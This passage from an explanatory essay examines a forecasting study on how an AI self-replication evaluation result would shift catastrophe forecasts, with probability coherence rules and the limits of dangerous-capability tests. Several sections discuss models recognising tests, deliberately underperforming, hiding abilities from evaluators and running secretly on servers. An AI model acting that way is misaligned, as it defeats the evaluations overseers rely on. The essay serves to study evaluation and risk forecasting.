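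The concerned group's main reason for raising their forecasts was timing. Xander started at 35% and added 10 percentage points because a positive finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer than expected.

James was the only skeptic to say that these abilities probably weren't dangerous. James pointed out that a model might have all three only barely, and that the question doesn't require it to harm anyone or be able to improve itself. James also said the finding would push people to work harder on safeguards. Similarly, Blake objected that the question was less about misalignment than about whether evaluators could pressure a model into behavior they would regard as a warning sign. Blake would have put the chance of a yes far lower if the question had asked about a model doing these things unprompted, in the wild.

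The distinction between what a model can do when pushed and what it does by itself is important for interpreting Blake's answer. Blake put the chance of a positive finding at 15%, one of the higher figures among the skeptics, but expected to learn almost nothing from it. That is how someone should respond if they think evaluators will report the ability fairly readily whether or not AI is on course for catastrophe.

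Other forecasters would have found a positive report partly reassuring. Zoe would have been slightly less worried, because it would show that evaluators were working well enough to reveal such behavior by 2030. Riley thought an adequate policy response would be more likely but dangerous AI would arrive sooner, and wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out." Yael called a positive report "probably a moderately doomy signal" and admitted to being really confused.

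This confusion is reasonable, because the researchers asked participants to suppose that the question had resolved positively and then give a probability of catastrophe. Most participants seem to have considered everything a positive result would suggest about the world in 2030: that models had the abilities, that someone competent had been looking for them, and that the world had survived the test and now knew about the danger. The first is bad news and the others are mostly good, and participants weighed them differently.

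A positive finding would lower Ume's forecast from 60% to 3%, an extreme case of the reassuring interpretation. Ume argued that an aligned system powerful enough to pass the test would show evaluators what it could do. Evaluators would see a misaligned system pass only if it was clever enough to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, not clever enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and foolish enough to reveal its abilities. Ume thought this combination was unlikely. Most of the 6% chance of a positive finding therefore came from futures in which people had already built an aligned system, so a positive finding would be very good news.

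Ume's argument depends on a model that can pass the test being close to able to take over the world. If abilities grow gradually and evaluators test each new model, the first to pass will probably be barely able to, and it might pass because the evaluators told it to try. The rules also accept tests that closely simulate real conditions, so evaluators wouldn't have to risk the open environment that Ume thought they would avoid. A positive finding reached that way would be little evidence of whether anyone had solved alignment. Ume's answer is coherent, but it assumes a very particular kind of positive finding, and evaluators could easily get a positive finding in another way.

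### The best convergent question, and why it closes only 5% of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and worked out which of the questions resolving by 2030 would most reduce each pair's disagreement. The replication question came first for 49 pairs, 33 with the hour-long version and 16 with the ten-minute version. No other question came first for more than seven pairs.

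Despite that success, the question would remove only 5.35% of the disagreement for the median pair. This pair was Blake and Yael:

| | Now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's forecast | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's forecast | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement on the log scale | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

A positive finding would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Only a negative finding would bring them closer. Blake put the chance of a positive finding at 15% and Yael at 31.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 22.17%. Using that probability, their expected disagreement on the log scale after the result is 0.466, which is 5.35% less than it is now.

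Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7, a reduction of 4.6%. The study instead gives 21.48 points, which is 22.7 less 5.35%, but that 5.35% reduction is measured on the log scale. The difference is small, and either way about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

Even this modest narrowing depends on whose probability of a yes is used. At Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now. Yael's forecast would rise after a yes and fall after a no, and at those odds the two cancel out on average, while Blake's forecast barely moves either way. At Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points, because Blake thinks the answer will probably be no, which would lower Yael's forecast. The expected narrowing therefore comes from their disagreement about how likely a yes is, and if Blake came to share Yael's view of that,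 neither of them could expect the answer to bring them closer.

The same pattern holds for the groups as a whole. Both think a negative finding is more likely, and after one the median concerned participant's forecast would be 22.78%. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the concerned group would take seven more years of AI progress without these abilities as a good sign. Most people in both groups would lower their forecasts, rather than the two groups moving toward each other, and the concerned participants have more room to lower theirs.

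A positive finding could bring a pair's forecasts closer together if it alarmed the skeptic and reassured the concerned participant. For many pairs the result would make no difference, and a few would expect to disagree more.

Even if evaluators found these abilities, the groups would still be far apart, with median forecasts of 1% for the skeptics and 25% for the concerned group. They disagree mostly about what happens later. They gave nearly the same probability, 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

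The skeptics expected such a long delay because they thought a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, robots would lag behind software, and people might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. They also thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult. Their median forecast of the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% for the other group.

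The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The skeptics saw a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. The skeptics spread this risk over centuries, while the concerned group placed most of it before 2100. A replication test in 2030 can show whether one dangerous ability has arrived early, but not much about how long people could keep control of systems that have it, which is closer to what the groups disagree about.

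### The skeptics' low odds of a yes

The skeptics' information value is tiny partly because they are confident that the answer will be no. Eight of the 11 skeptics put the chance of a yes at 4% or less, and the lowest figure was 0.0001%. The concerned group's answers ranged from 3% to 60%. When Rosenberg and colleagues substituted the concerned group's probabilities of a yes, the skeptics' median information value rose about 120-fold, from 0.00000076 to 0.000091. Substituting the skeptics' probabilities reduced the concerned group's median only from 0.0032 to 0.0018.

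If the concerned group is right about the chance of a yes, the replication question is far more valuable to the skeptics than they think. Kim, the clearest case, gave a yes a 1 in 1,000 chance but expected to raise the forecast 250-fold if it happened.

The 120-fold increase still wouldn't bring the skeptics close to the concerned group. Someone with the skeptics' median views might come to accept that a yes has a 25% chance. If this person still expects to be at 1% after a yes and about 0.09% after a no, today's forecast has to rise from 0.1% to about 0.32%. The new forecast would be more than triple the old one but still almost 80 times lower than the concerned group's.

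### How much weight 22 people can bear

The researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly and could explain themselves. That was sensible for a study of disagreement, but the medians can't be generalized to all superforecasters or AI experts. A skeptical group drawn from machine learning researchers, for example, might have reacted differently to a replication test. The participants had also spent weeks reading one another's arguments, so their answers aren't 22 independent opinions. The 121 pairs are even less independent, since each person appears in 11 of them.

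Rosenberg and colleagues checked how much the results depended on who took part. Many times over, they drew a new group of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the median information values. In the concerned group, the replication question was one of the few that stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the order of many questions was mostly noise, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would learn more from this test than from another.

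Resampling measures only the uncertainty that comes from having few participants. It doesn't measure how well people like these forecast catastrophe or predict their own reactions to evidence. Several participants themselves doubted that they could forecast catastrophe well. Gus, who entered numbers as precise as 3.5%, thought that "long-term forecasts of this nature are very unreliable".

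## Why coherent forecasts can expect only small shifts

Most of the 22 forecasters expected to learn little from the replication question, and some of them could hardly have expected more. A person's forecasts are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, and those rules limit how far the person can expect a forecast to move. Someone who starts at 0.1% can expect only a very small shift. But the limits apply to what the person expects before the result comes in, and a result they thought unlikely can still multiply their forecast many times over.

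### Today's forecast is the average of later ones

When Rosenberg and colleagues worked out each forecast after a no, they relied on today's forecast being the average of the two possible later ones. The same is true however many results a test could have. If *r* is the one result that a forecaster will see, the average later forecast is

$$\sum_r P(r)\,P(U \mid r) = \sum_r P(U \text{ and } r) = P(U)$$

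The first step is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the results occurs in every possible future, so the joint probabilities of catastrophe and each result add up to the total probability of catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave the rule its popular name, although *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* credits the equality to Goldstein in 1983. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 Spee described how accusers took both fear and calm as proof of a prisoner's guilt, since witches supposedly put on a bold front. Fear and calm can't both be evidence of guilt, because if one makes guilt more likely, the other has to make it less likely.

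With a yes-or-no question, the rule becomes a balance between the possible rise and the possible fall:

$$P(C)\,[P(U \mid C) - P(U)] = P(\text{not } C)\,[P(U) - P(U \mid \text{not } C)]$$

The imaginary skeptic with exactly the group's median views sees a 1% chance of a positive report, which would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. In a million possible futures, 1,000 end in catastrophe and 10,000 contain a positive report. Of those 10,000, 100 end in catastrophe. The other 900 catastrophes fall among the 990,000 futures without a positive report, so the absence of one lowers the forecast only to 0.091%, while a positive report multiplies it by ten. The 1% chance of rising by 0.9 percentage points exactly balances the 99% chance of falling by 0.009 points.

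The balance also applies to someone who distrusts negative results because models could hide their abilities from evaluators. If their current forecast and their probability of a yes stay the same, they can lower the forecast less after a no only if they also raise it less after a yes.

The imaginary skeptic is 99% sure which way the forecast will move. The rule allows this, because it only requires the average of the possible later forecasts to equal the current one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election is also 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise that to 100%. They can't move to 100% tonight, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will drop them to 0%. This example contradicts some accounts of the rule. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on how language models revise their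 beliefs, infers that nobody should be able to use the starting belief to predict the direction of a rational change.

### At most one chance in *k*

Suppose a forecaster's current probability is *p*, and they see a probability *q* that it will grow at least *k*-fold. Even if the forecast fell to zero in every other case, the average later forecast would be at least *q* × *k* × *p*. Coherence requires that average to equal *p*, so *q* can be at most 1/*k*. A coherent forecaster can therefore give at most a 50% chance to their forecast doubling, and one at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to reaching 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues list this limit among the possible reasons the skeptics expected so little from any question.

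The same limit applies to the chance of *ever* reaching *k* times the starting forecast, however many results arrive. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces this version to Jean Ville, who published it in 1939, and *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), a paper on analyzing neural data, sketches a proof. The proof freezes the forecast when it first reaches *k* times its starting value. Freezing it doesn't change its average, because the forecaster expects no net movement after that point. The argument for a single result then applies to the frozen forecast at any later date.

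The chance that a forecast rises *k*-fold comes close to 1/*k* if evidence arrives gradually and the truth eventually comes out. Under those conditions, a skeptic's forecast that starts at 0.1% has to pass through 1% before it can go higher, and if it never reaches 1%, it eventually falls to zero. The skeptic should therefore see about a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold rise to 1%. No catastrophe would follow in 99 of every 100 cases where that happened.

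The limit is much less restrictive for the concerned group. A skeptic at 0.1% can assign at most a 1 in 250 chance to ever reaching 25%. Someone at 25% can assign a chance of up to about 75% to ever falling to 0.1%, because the probability of *no* catastrophe would only have to grow from 75% to 99.9%. A concerned forecaster can therefore coherently expect to become a skeptic. Near-certain pessimists are as constrained as skeptics. As Carlsmith points out, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can assign at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

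Coherence also limits how much a forecast can be expected to move in total. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) shows that a coherent person's expected movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes in their forecast *p*, equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, measured as *p*(1 − *p*). Someone at 25% has an uncertainty of 0.1875. Each change of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the movement, so this person can expect at most about 19 such changes before the truth is known.

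Anyone whose forecast swings ten points with every new model will exceed this fairly soon, and someone whose forecast swings that much with their daily mood will exceed it within three weeks. Carlsmith admits that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others he can barely remember the argument for worrying. He mentions a suggestion by the researcher Katja Grace that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, a person's forecast on a given day depends on which part they have in mind.

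### A small expected shift can hide a large actual one

Before the answer arrives, the imaginary skeptic expects the forecast to move up or down by an average of 0.018 percentage points. If the answer is yes, it will move by 0.9 percentage points, 50 times as much. "This test would barely change my forecast" could therefore mean that a positive result is unlikely, or that even a positive result would hardly matter. The skeptic could say it only in the first sense.

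Coherence would have permitted an even larger jump. Since the catastrophes that follow a yes can't outnumber all catastrophes, *P(U|C)* can be at most *P(U)* divided by *P(C)*:

| Chance of a yes | Highest forecast after a yes, starting from 0.1% | Highest forecast after a yes, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.17% | 42% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 28% |

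The imaginary skeptic's forecast could have risen to 10%, but it rose only to 1% because the skeptic assumed that 900 of the 1,000 catastrophes happen in futures where evaluators have reported nothing by 2030. That assumption is an opinion about AI that the rules of probability don't require.

The table also weakens a common explanation for the concerned group's small shifts, which is that they already expected the finding. That would explain a small shift by someone who thought a yes was 90% likely, since a forecast of 25% could then rise only to 28%. But nobody in the concerned group put the chance of a yes above 60%, and most put it far lower. Yael could coherently have gone from 22.9% to as high as 73% but went only to 30.5%, so she must have had other reasons for moving so little.

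### The participant who expected to become more worried

One skeptic in the 2023 study, whom Rosenberg and colleagues list only as Participant 21, discovered the averaging rule by accident. The participant's forecast had started at 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. On a video call, Participant 21 asked how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change that forecast. The participant put the chance at about 50% and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. In the participant's words, "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." Participant 21 raised the forecast tenfold, and later raised it tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

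The first step of this reasoning is sound. If there is a 50% chance that the forecast will rise and a 50% chance that it will stay the same, the average later forecast is higher than the present one, so these expectations are inconsistent. But instead of raising the present forecast, the participant could have decided that seven uneventful years would lower it. For example, a 50% chance of the forecast rising by half balances a 50% chance of it falling by half.

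The argument also doesn't show how far to raise the forecast. If uneventful years would leave the forecast unchanged, a tenfold increase is right only if Participant 21 expected eventful years to raise it 19-fold. Participant 21 gave no such figure.

Skeptics can sometimes coherently expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying so after a mile. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%, even though you still expect to survive.

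Many skeptics expect highly capable AI but think it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one of them puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, shares the group's median view that AI is 90% likely to outperform humans at most work by 2100, and thinks a catastrophe would require such AI. Their forecast will probably rise as the arrival of such AI becomes certain, but only to about 0.11%. Expecting such AI to arrive therefore can't justify a tenfold increase in the forecast.

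A simpler explanation is that the original number was never carefully considered. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then change it to one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Their forecast has grown ten-billion-fold without any strong new evidence.

Participant 21's forecast grew 100-fold during the project, which by the 1/*k* limit should have had at most a 1% chance of happening. In such cases, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number, without moving it back toward the old one for consistency. He had done this himself, more than doubling his estimate soon after he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then, so his 5% implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if it did. He realized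 that if he were actually facing such systems, he would be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant.

### Distance and offsetting news

Coherence alone doesn't explain why a positive answer would move someone like Yael so little. One reason Rosenberg and colleagues offer is that the years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100, so they can't supply much of the evidence. A negative answer might add little beyond the passage of time. The imaginary skeptic expects seven years without a positive report to lower a 0.1% risk to 0.091%. If that risk were spread evenly over 77 years, seven safe years alone would lower it by the same amount.

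Distance in time is a weak reason by itself, however, because early events can show how the later decades are likely to go. The median LEAP expert's forecast for 2100 differs fivefold depending on whether AI progress to 2030 is slow or rapid. Rosenberg and colleagues also never asked for forecasts that assumed several surprising answers at once. Seven years of evidence might together move a forecast a long way, even if the answer to each question would move it only slightly.

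Another reason, which confused Riley and Yael, is that a positive report would be bad news about what models can do but good news about detection and response. Likelihood ratios show how these might offset each other. Suppose models develop the ability by 2030 three times as often in futures that end in catastrophe as in those that don't. Suppose also that, among futures where models have the ability, evaluators find and report it half as often in the catastrophic ones. The ratio for a positive report is then 3 × ½, or 1.5, roughly what the concerned group's median change implies.

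This is a coherent reason for a small shift, but it holds only if the good and bad news arrive together. If investigators discovered the ability only because a model had been running secretly on rented servers for months, there would be little good news about detection, and the full ratio of 3 would raise a forecast of 22.9% to 47%.

### Pricing in an event

Scott Alexander argues in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) that people who have properly allowed for shocking events in their forecasts should learn very little from most of them when they happen. His main example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose that before the pandemic someone thought the chance of a lab leak causing a pandemic was equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade. Their overall forecast would be about 21%. Proof that COVID-19 was a leak would raise their forecast for the next decade to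 about 27.5%, while proof that it wasn't would lower it to about 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too.

The change is small largely because leaks already had a decent chance under both theories. If the chance under the second theory had been 0.1% instead of 10%, the same proof would have doubled the forecast, from about 17% to 33%. Alexander accepts this, and his list of exceptions includes events that people thought almost impossible, events that reveal a flaw in someone's whole model, and cases where people learn how something works rather than just seeing one more example of it.

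For most skeptics, a positive answer to the replication question would be one of these exceptions, because they gave it a very low probability. It would also mark a lasting change rather than another instance of something that happens every few years, like a mass shooting, because once one leading model can replicate, later ones probably can too. Alexander's argument applies better to the concerned forecasters, who thought a positive answer was more likely than not.

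Carlsmith is worried about the opposite mistake, in which people claim their forecast already accounts for something when it doesn't. Writing in 2023, he imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". This person put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, for an overall forecast of 18%. GPT-6 then turns out just as they expected, and their forecast rises to 50%. If that reaction is reasonable, their original forecast should have been 42%. The mistake could cost them money. Before GPT-6 came out, they would have agreed that, if it proved scary smart, they would sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30. By the time they had to sell it, they would think it was worth $50.

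Carlsmith and Alexander agree about the arithmetic but differ over what to do when someone said 20% in advance and feels 50% when the time comes. The two numbers are inconsistent, but the averaging rule doesn't determine which one to change. Alexander would usually keep the earlier number, since he thinks people overreact to drama. Carlsmith would usually change it, because his future self will have seen more. He makes an exception for people who know that their later judgment will be worse, such as someone with a flying phobia who will overestimate the risk of a crash once on board. The rule therefore applies only to changes of mind that a forecaster would consider justified. Participant 21 predicted a change without saying whether it would be justified.

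### What someone can still learn from an event they expected

For a replication report, the choice between Alexander and Carlsmith depends on whether the reaction comes from new information or only from the report's vividness. The report could contain plenty of new information even for someone who never doubted it would come.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that evaluators will eventually report full replication ability, and thinks the report is as likely to come by 2030 as after it. They put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if it comes by 2030 and 10% if it comes later, so their forecast today is 20%. They also think an early report has an 80% chance of involving models that followed evaluators' instructions, in which case they would put catastrophe at 25%, and a 20% chance of involving models that acted unprompted, in which case they would put it at 50%.

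This forecaster is already certain that a report will come, so its arrival alone doesn't change their forecast. Its timing can raise the forecast from 20% to 30%, and the detail that the model acted unprompted can raise it further to 50%. Before the report, there was a one-in-ten chance that its details would multiply the forecast by 2.5, well within the 1/*k* limit of 40%.

The replication question leaves out most of these details. A yes could mean that a model barely passed in 2030 with a lot of help, or that one passed easily in 2025. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people fill in the gaps to suit their existing views, so someone who thinks dangerous AI is very unlikely will mostly picture harmless cases that only technically meet the rules, while a worried person will picture something more alarming. Each forecast after a yes is therefore an average over the kinds of yes the forecaster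 finds plausible. A skeptic who expects to move from 0.1% to 0.25% after a yes might coherently go much higher after a specific report.

People's responses to a result can also change the forecast. Alexander thinks dramatic events matter mainly because they help people act together. Hollywood insiders already knew about sexual abuse in their industry, he argues, but the allegations against Harvey Weinstein convinced each of them that others would support a campaign against it. A widely expected replication report could do the same for AI regulation. A forecaster can allow for that possibility in advance, but can't know whether it will happen. If governments did nothing in the year after the report, the forecast of catastrophe should rise, even if the report had contained no surprises.

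Forecasters can prepare by writing down, before any results arrive, what their forecast would be after each of several specific reports. Yudkowsky says scientists record their predictions in advance because people who see only one of the possible results can easily convince themselves that it supports what they already believed. If a report then matches one of the written descriptions and the forecaster still wants to move much further than planned, the details in that description can't explain the extra movement, because the written forecast already took them into account. Either the written forecast was too low, as Carlsmith would suspect, or the forecaster is overreacting, as Alexander would suspect.

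## How strong a piece of evidence a test result is

Some details of a test report show whether models really have an ability, and others show how much that ability would matter. Forecasters need to judge the two separately, because even a very accurate test of an ability may be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

### From result to ability to catastrophe

Let *R* be a positive test result, such as a report that a leading model can replicate, and let *K* mean that some leading model really can. Suppose a forecaster makes four estimates:

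- Evaluators report the ability in 80% of the futures where models have it, so *P(R|K)* = 0.8.
- They mistakenly report it in 10% of the futures where models lack it, so *P(R|not K)* = 0.1.
- Models have the ability in 60% of the futures that end in catastrophe, so *P(K|U)* = 0.6.
- Models have it in 30% of the futures that don't, so *P(K|not U)* = 0.3.

The first two estimates describe the test. They imply that a positive result is 8 times as likely when models have the ability as when they don't, so a positive result is strong evidence that they have it. If the forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the estimates imply a 31.5% chance that models have the ability. That chance rises to 79% after a positive result and falls to 9% after a negative one.

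The forecast of catastrophe moves much less. Some catastrophic futures don't involve the ability and many safe futures do, so the forecaster has to average over both cases:

$$P(R \mid U) = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.52$$

$$P(R \mid \text{not } U) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

A positive result has a likelihood ratio for catastrophe of 0.52 divided by 0.31, or only 1.68. It raises the 5% forecast to 8.1%, while a negative result lowers it to 3.5%.

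A better test wouldn't help much. If evaluators never made a mistake, the ratio would be 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2, and a positive result would raise the forecast to 9.5%. The test's share of maximum would rise from 2.3% to 4.6%. So the shares of around 1% in the 2023 study don't prove that the forecasters thought poorly of the test, because even a flawless test is worth little to someone who expects many safe futures to contain models that can replicate.

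The ratio for catastrophe can't exceed the ratio for either link. In the example, the test's ratio would cap it at 8 even if models had the ability in every catastrophic future and in no safe one. Kim, the skeptic whose answers implied a ratio of about 260, therefore had to believe both that the ability would be extremely rare in safe futures and that evaluators would wrongly report it in fewer than 0.4% of the futures without it. Kim's worry about models passing a "toy threshold" concerns this rate of false reports.

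Evaluators can study how often their tests go wrong, but nobody has a way to measure the 0.6 and the 0.3 in the example. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what it would take to check one argument for extinction, about a very powerful AI agent with slightly wrong goals. A useful simulation would have to let the agent take apart almost anything around it, include an outcome that stands for extinction, and leave the agent some way around its restrictions, such as copying itself. It would also have to be simple enough for experts to work out the agent's best strategy, but each of the first three conditions makes it more complicated. A real-world experiment is out of the question. The paper takes no position on whether the danger is real, but concludes that current scientific methods may be unable to detect it. For now, the link from ability to catastrophe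 is a matter of judgment, and in the example it limits the strength of the evidence more than the test's errors do.

### When the result matters in other ways

The calculation assumes that *R* bears on *U* only through *K*, so someone who already knew whether models had the ability would learn nothing more about catastrophe from the test result. This assumption could be false in several ways.

Evaluators may detect the ability less often in futures that go badly, as in the earlier example of offsetting news. If they would detect it in 80% of the safe futures where it exists but in only 45% of the catastrophic ones, the ratio falls from 1.68 to 1. A positive report is then no evidence of catastrophe, although it is still strong evidence of the ability. Protective rules adopted in response to a report also lower the ratio.

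Other effects make a positive result stronger evidence. A model that passes a replication test has probably also shown that it can work alone for a long time and get around obstacles. Those abilities could contribute to a catastrophe that involves no replication, so a forecaster who considers only replication will underestimate how much the result should change their forecast.

The simple model can still be useful, but a forecaster who uses it should ask whether *P(R|K)* would be the same in good and bad futures. Ume's forecast would have dropped from 60% to 3% after a positive finding, which implies that Ume expected *P(R|K)* to differ greatly between them.

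### What a positive result establishes

A model that completes a task can do at least that task. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat this as the most certain knowledge that evaluations provide. Inferring a real-world ability from the result is less certain.

Evaluators usually have to test a substitute for the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons. Evaluators can't check whether an amateur could build one with AI, but they can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about the process. Tests of whether a model can copy itself have the same problem. The model may have succeeded once in many attempts, or evaluators may have split the job into steps and supplied the tools. The test network may have had a planted flaw and nobody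 defending it. Any of these conditions makes a true report of success weaker evidence that the model could copy itself onto well-defended machines and stay there.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* suggests treating the path to harm as a ladder. A would-be attacker already has some of the rungs, AI supplies others, and some are still missing. Evaluators should therefore ask how much closer a model's performance brings someone to causing harm, as well as whether the model completes the task. A model that supplies three rungs out of ten may help someone who already has the other seven a great deal while making no difference to anyone else.

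In the example, false alarms and missed detections have different effects on a 5% forecast:

| Test | Reports the ability when present | Reports it when absent | Forecast after a positive | Forecast after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 10% | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| More false alarms | 80% | 30% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| More missed detections | 50% | 10% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 9.5% | 2.9% |

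If a dangerous-capability test is too easy, a model can pass it without having the capability. Such false alarms mainly weaken the test's positive results as evidence. They don't necessarily make its negative results less trustworthy, because those are weakened mainly by missed detections.

### What a negative result leaves open

A failed attempt shows only that the model didn't succeed with the prompts, tools, time and money that the evaluators gave it. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out a model's full ability. In one case they describe, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in an initial test. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw, and all of them with repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's abilities,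 without details of the test setup, is a claim about one test configuration.

Evaluations give a lower bound on what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) provides some evidence for this, noting that people often discover unexpected abilities after a system's release. Negative results are even weaker evidence when a model recognizes the test or deliberately underperforms.

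How thoroughly evaluators should draw out a model's abilities depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will misuse the model, evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at getting results from it. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. If the worry is that the model will act on its own, they have to get close to the limit of its abilities, because a misaligned system might use abilities that no human found. The replication question is about this second danger, so negative results on it are harder to trust. Even for misuse, companies have not shown that their testing is thorough enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's framework as conceding that others may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out abilities than the developer's own testers do, and reports finding no argument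 that the testing was thorough enough.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) replies that decision makers can treat results as lower bounds and add a safety margin. That seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to release a model, though they still have to guess how large the margin should be.

Forecasters can learn from a negative result even though, as Barnett and Thiergart rightly say, it can't prove a model safe. They also say it isn't strong evidence that the ability is absent, but that depends on the miss rate. In the example, where evaluators miss the ability 20% of the time, one negative result cuts the chance that models have it from 31.5% to 9%. If evaluators miss it half the time, the chance still falls to 20%. A forecaster would be justified in ignoring a negative result altogether only if they thought evaluators were no more likely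 to report the ability when it exists than when it doesn't.

### How late the warning comes

Missed detections also delay warnings, because evaluators may not find an ability until several AI models after it first appeared. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this delay mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

One model of dangerous-capability testing relies on the assumptions that a single number, *y*, can describe how dangerous a system's abilities are and that evaluators can order their tests along that scale. Test sensitivity, *r(y)*, is the rate at which tests detect danger at level *y*. Evaluators estimate the system's danger as the highest level that any test detected. Tests aimed above the system's true level never detect anything, so the model has no false positives, and the estimate can be too low but not too high.

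If the true level is *y<sub>t</sub>*, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *y* is

$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the test sensitivity between *y* and the truth. For the estimate to be as low as *y*, every test in that interval must have missed, which is less likely when the interval is longer or the tests are better. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the estimate falls short of the truth by about 1/*k* on average once *y<sub>t</sub>* is well above zero.

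In the simplest example, danger runs from 0 to 10, rises by one unit per time step, and becomes unacceptable at 5. Two groups of evaluators have constant sensitivities, and one group is four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive group detects the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps, while the other takes 1.5 steps when it detects the crossing at all and has just under a 10% chance of missing it.

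In the next scenario, the evaluators run short of money, and test sensitivity drops sharply above level 6. The better tests have about a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing, and the worse ones have a 40% chance. If the unacceptable level is higher, where there are few tests, both kinds miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

We can use the earlier estimates of 0.6 and 0.3 to connect these figures to forecasts of catastrophe, which Bova and colleagues don't do. Starting from a forecast of 5%, a negative result lowers it to 3.2% if evaluators miss the ability 10% of the time, to 3.9% if they miss it 40% of the time, and to 4.7% if they miss it 80% of the time. These miss rates apply once danger has reached the top of the scale. They are higher soon after a system crosses the threshold. When a system is one unit past it, the better tests miss it about 14% of the time and the worse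 ones 61%. A negative result is therefore weakest as evidence soon after the crossing, when an early warning would be most useful.

In the model, a good record can also mislead. In one simulation, AI companies pay for plenty of tests at first but spend less on new ones as competition grows. The estimates look accurate for a while, but they fall far behind once systems move beyond the danger levels that the early tests cover. Concentrating all the tests around one danger level doesn't solve the problem, because evaluators then can't see the trend leading up to it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers.

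All of these numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer a sensitivity from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, because pass rates on a set of tasks don't measure how often the same tests would miss a real ability. The single scale is also a big simplification, since a model might be excellent at breaking into networks but hopeless at earning money, and it needs both skills to replicate. The qualitative result probably holds despite these problems: if evaluators stop building harder tests, they will gradually come to find no danger only because they haven't tested for it.

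### Warnings from simpler abilities

To get an earlier warning, evaluators test for precursors, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model might learn to rent a server before it could secretly keep itself running on hundreds of them. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, companies currently set a safety buffer by choosing a pass mark that they expect a model to reach some number of months, or some amount of "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods), before it has the full ability.

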